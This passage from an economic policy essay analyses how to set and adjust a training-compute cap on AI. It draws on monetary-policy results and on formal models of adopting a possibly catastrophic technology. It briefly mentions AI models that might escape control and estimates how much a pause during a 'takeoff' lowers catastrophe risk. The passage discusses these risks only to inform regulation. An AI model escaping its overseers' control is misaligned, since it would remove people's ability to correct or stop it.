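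A preset schedule needs a growing margin because its errors accumulate. If forecast errors grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, as assumed earlier, and α = 4, the cap should be 1.5 times tighter than the central forecast after one year, 5 times after two and 42 times after three. Reviewers who measure efficiency afresh each year, with a typical error of 0.4 orders of magnitude, need a cap only 2.1 times tighter than their central estimate. Even if they always set it 0.3 orders of magnitude above that level, they do better than a schedule with the right margins after 1.8 years, compared with 1.7 under squared losses. They do better than a schedule that follows the central forecast after 1.3 years (own calculations). Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason for a tighter cap under either arrangement, but hardly a reason to prefer a fixed schedule.

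The result depends heavily on α, and people who disagree about AI will choose different values. Someone who shares Bostrom's worry about delay might even choose a negative α, which would put the best cap above the central estimate. The result also depends on the normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than it implies, the expected loss can be infinite at every cap, and the formula no longer helps. Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change in 2009. One remedy is to put a finite figure on the worst possible outcome.

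Nobody knows where the danger begins, but the formula also treats the intended level as known, so σ should include that uncertainty as well. MIRI's proposed cap is about a hundredth of the largest existing training runs, which MIRI does not yet consider dangerous. If those runs were the best guess at a safe limit, a hundredfold margin would be consistent with α = 4 and a typical error of one order of magnitude (own calculation).

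### Brainard's case for small steps

A well-known result in monetary economics seems to support the opposite. If a central bank's losses grow with the square of its misses, and it is unsure only about outside events such as next year's oil price, it should act as if its best forecast were certain. William Brainard showed in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) that a bank that is also unsure how strongly its own actions work should act less forcefully than it would if it knew their effect. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell compared this to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength.

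In the earlier example of a rule that responds to test scores, a gap of 6 points and an estimate of 12 points per tenfold change in computation led officials to cut the cap by half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times. If the figure of 12 has a typical error of 6, Brainard's formula gives

(12 × 6)/(12² + 6²) = 0.4

orders of magnitude, or a cut of 2.5 times (own calculation). A larger cut would bring the score closer to its target on average, but it would also magnify any error in the 12.

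Brainard's principle does not apply when the target is effective compute, because cutting the permitted FLOP tenfold cuts effective compute tenfold, whatever efficiency turns out to be. Like uncertainty about the oil price in monetary policy, uncertainty about efficiency affects the outcome but not the proportional effect of the cut. With squared losses, it is therefore no reason for a smaller cut (own application).

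Powell also names two situations in which doing too little is worse than doing too much. One is the threat of a severe event such as a financial crisis, and a dangerous AI would clearly be such an event. The other is when people start to doubt the inflation target. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, explain how caution can then be self-defeating. If inflation is about to fall below target and people foresee a timid response from the central bank, they expect lower inflation, which pushes inflation down further. The bank ends up making the large interest rate cuts it had hoped to avoid, and inflation is still off target. Timid reductions in a compute cap could backfire in the same way, because investors decide what to build based on the cap they expect (own comparison).

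Dupraz and colleagues quote Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". MIRI uses the analogy of a driver in fog, who brakes hard. Draghi's advice suits cases where standing still is safe, but an authority can't stand still by leaving a FLOP cap unchanged, because the cap keeps loosening in effect.

### Models of a risky technology

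*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In the model, sectors of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If a disaster shows the new technology to be harmful, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

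In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40 (own calculation). The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the possible damage grows with the technology, and because a short delay loses little compared with the large future gains. This holds only if the damage would exceed the benefits. If the damage would be small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

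By this reasoning, a cap's limit on effective compute should rise as evidence of safety accumulates, rather than stay at one level forever. The FLOP figure could still fall if efficiency grew faster than the limit. But years without incidents under a cap are evidence mainly about models below the cap, and much weaker evidence about what a larger model would do (own argument).

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society can learn just by waiting. If harms come to light only when people use a technology, society learns nothing by delaying. Suppose that in each of two periods full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The chance of harm is 30%, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Adopting the technology for one period loses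 0.2 on average but reveals whether it is harmful. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, the chance to continue with a safe one is worth 0.63, which outweighs the loss, so society should adopt at once. If adoption is irreversible, it should not adopt at all (own calculation in his set-up). At a somewhat lower risk, partial adoption can be worthwhile even when it is irreversible, because people learn from it.

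A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, so this is closer to the reversible case. Releasing the weights is irreversible, and training a model that might escape control could be too. This suggests learning as much as possible from models below the cap before raising it (own application). In a second paper, Gans finds that penalties after the fact, particularly liability for damage, often work better than restrictions in advance. But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

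In *Robust Technology Regulation*, MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model a developer who learns privately about a technology and wants to take it further than the regulator does. The policy that does best for the regulator in the worst case includes a hard quota, with free experimentation below it. A tax on development can fail badly, because a developer who sees no disaster may stay just optimistic enough to continue. If the regulator learns too, it should move the quota only when its own beliefs change. A cap authority would therefore need its own evidence of safety, and should not raise the cap because developers had become more confident (own application).

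In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn both by developing a technology and by waiting. One policy that does best in the worst case is a ceiling that the regulator resets each period to the level it would choose itself given the evidence so far. It is the only such policy that the regulator would never later want to abandon, so no law has to bind the regulator to it.

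The model has no equivalent of Kydland and Prescott's houses on the flood plain, which would explain why this seems to contradict their argument. The regulator in the model cares about the level of the technology and whether it is harmful, not about data centres that investors built because they expected a looser limit. If the model included idle data centres, the regulator could again be tempted to depart from its plan (own argument). An adaptive limit would then need some protection, such as a published ceiling or a restriction on building very large training clusters.

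Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature. They write that more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Their earlier paper gives a reason to be careful with that inference, because when harms are rare and extreme, a run of years without harm makes people more optimistic even if the technology is dangerous.

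The timing of a cap matters as well as its level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by 0.117. If the overall chance of catastrophe were 50%, this would lower it to about 44% (own calculation). Moving research compute into safety work during the pause increases the reduction in hazard to 0.255. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff goes on, because the AI systems already in use become more dangerous and later pauses have less risk left to prevent. After about 16 months in the model, another month's pause does more harm than good. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause near the end could still be right if stronger AI systems made safety research much more productive. Otherwise, a cap that governments were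 still negotiating 16 months into a takeoff would come too late to help.
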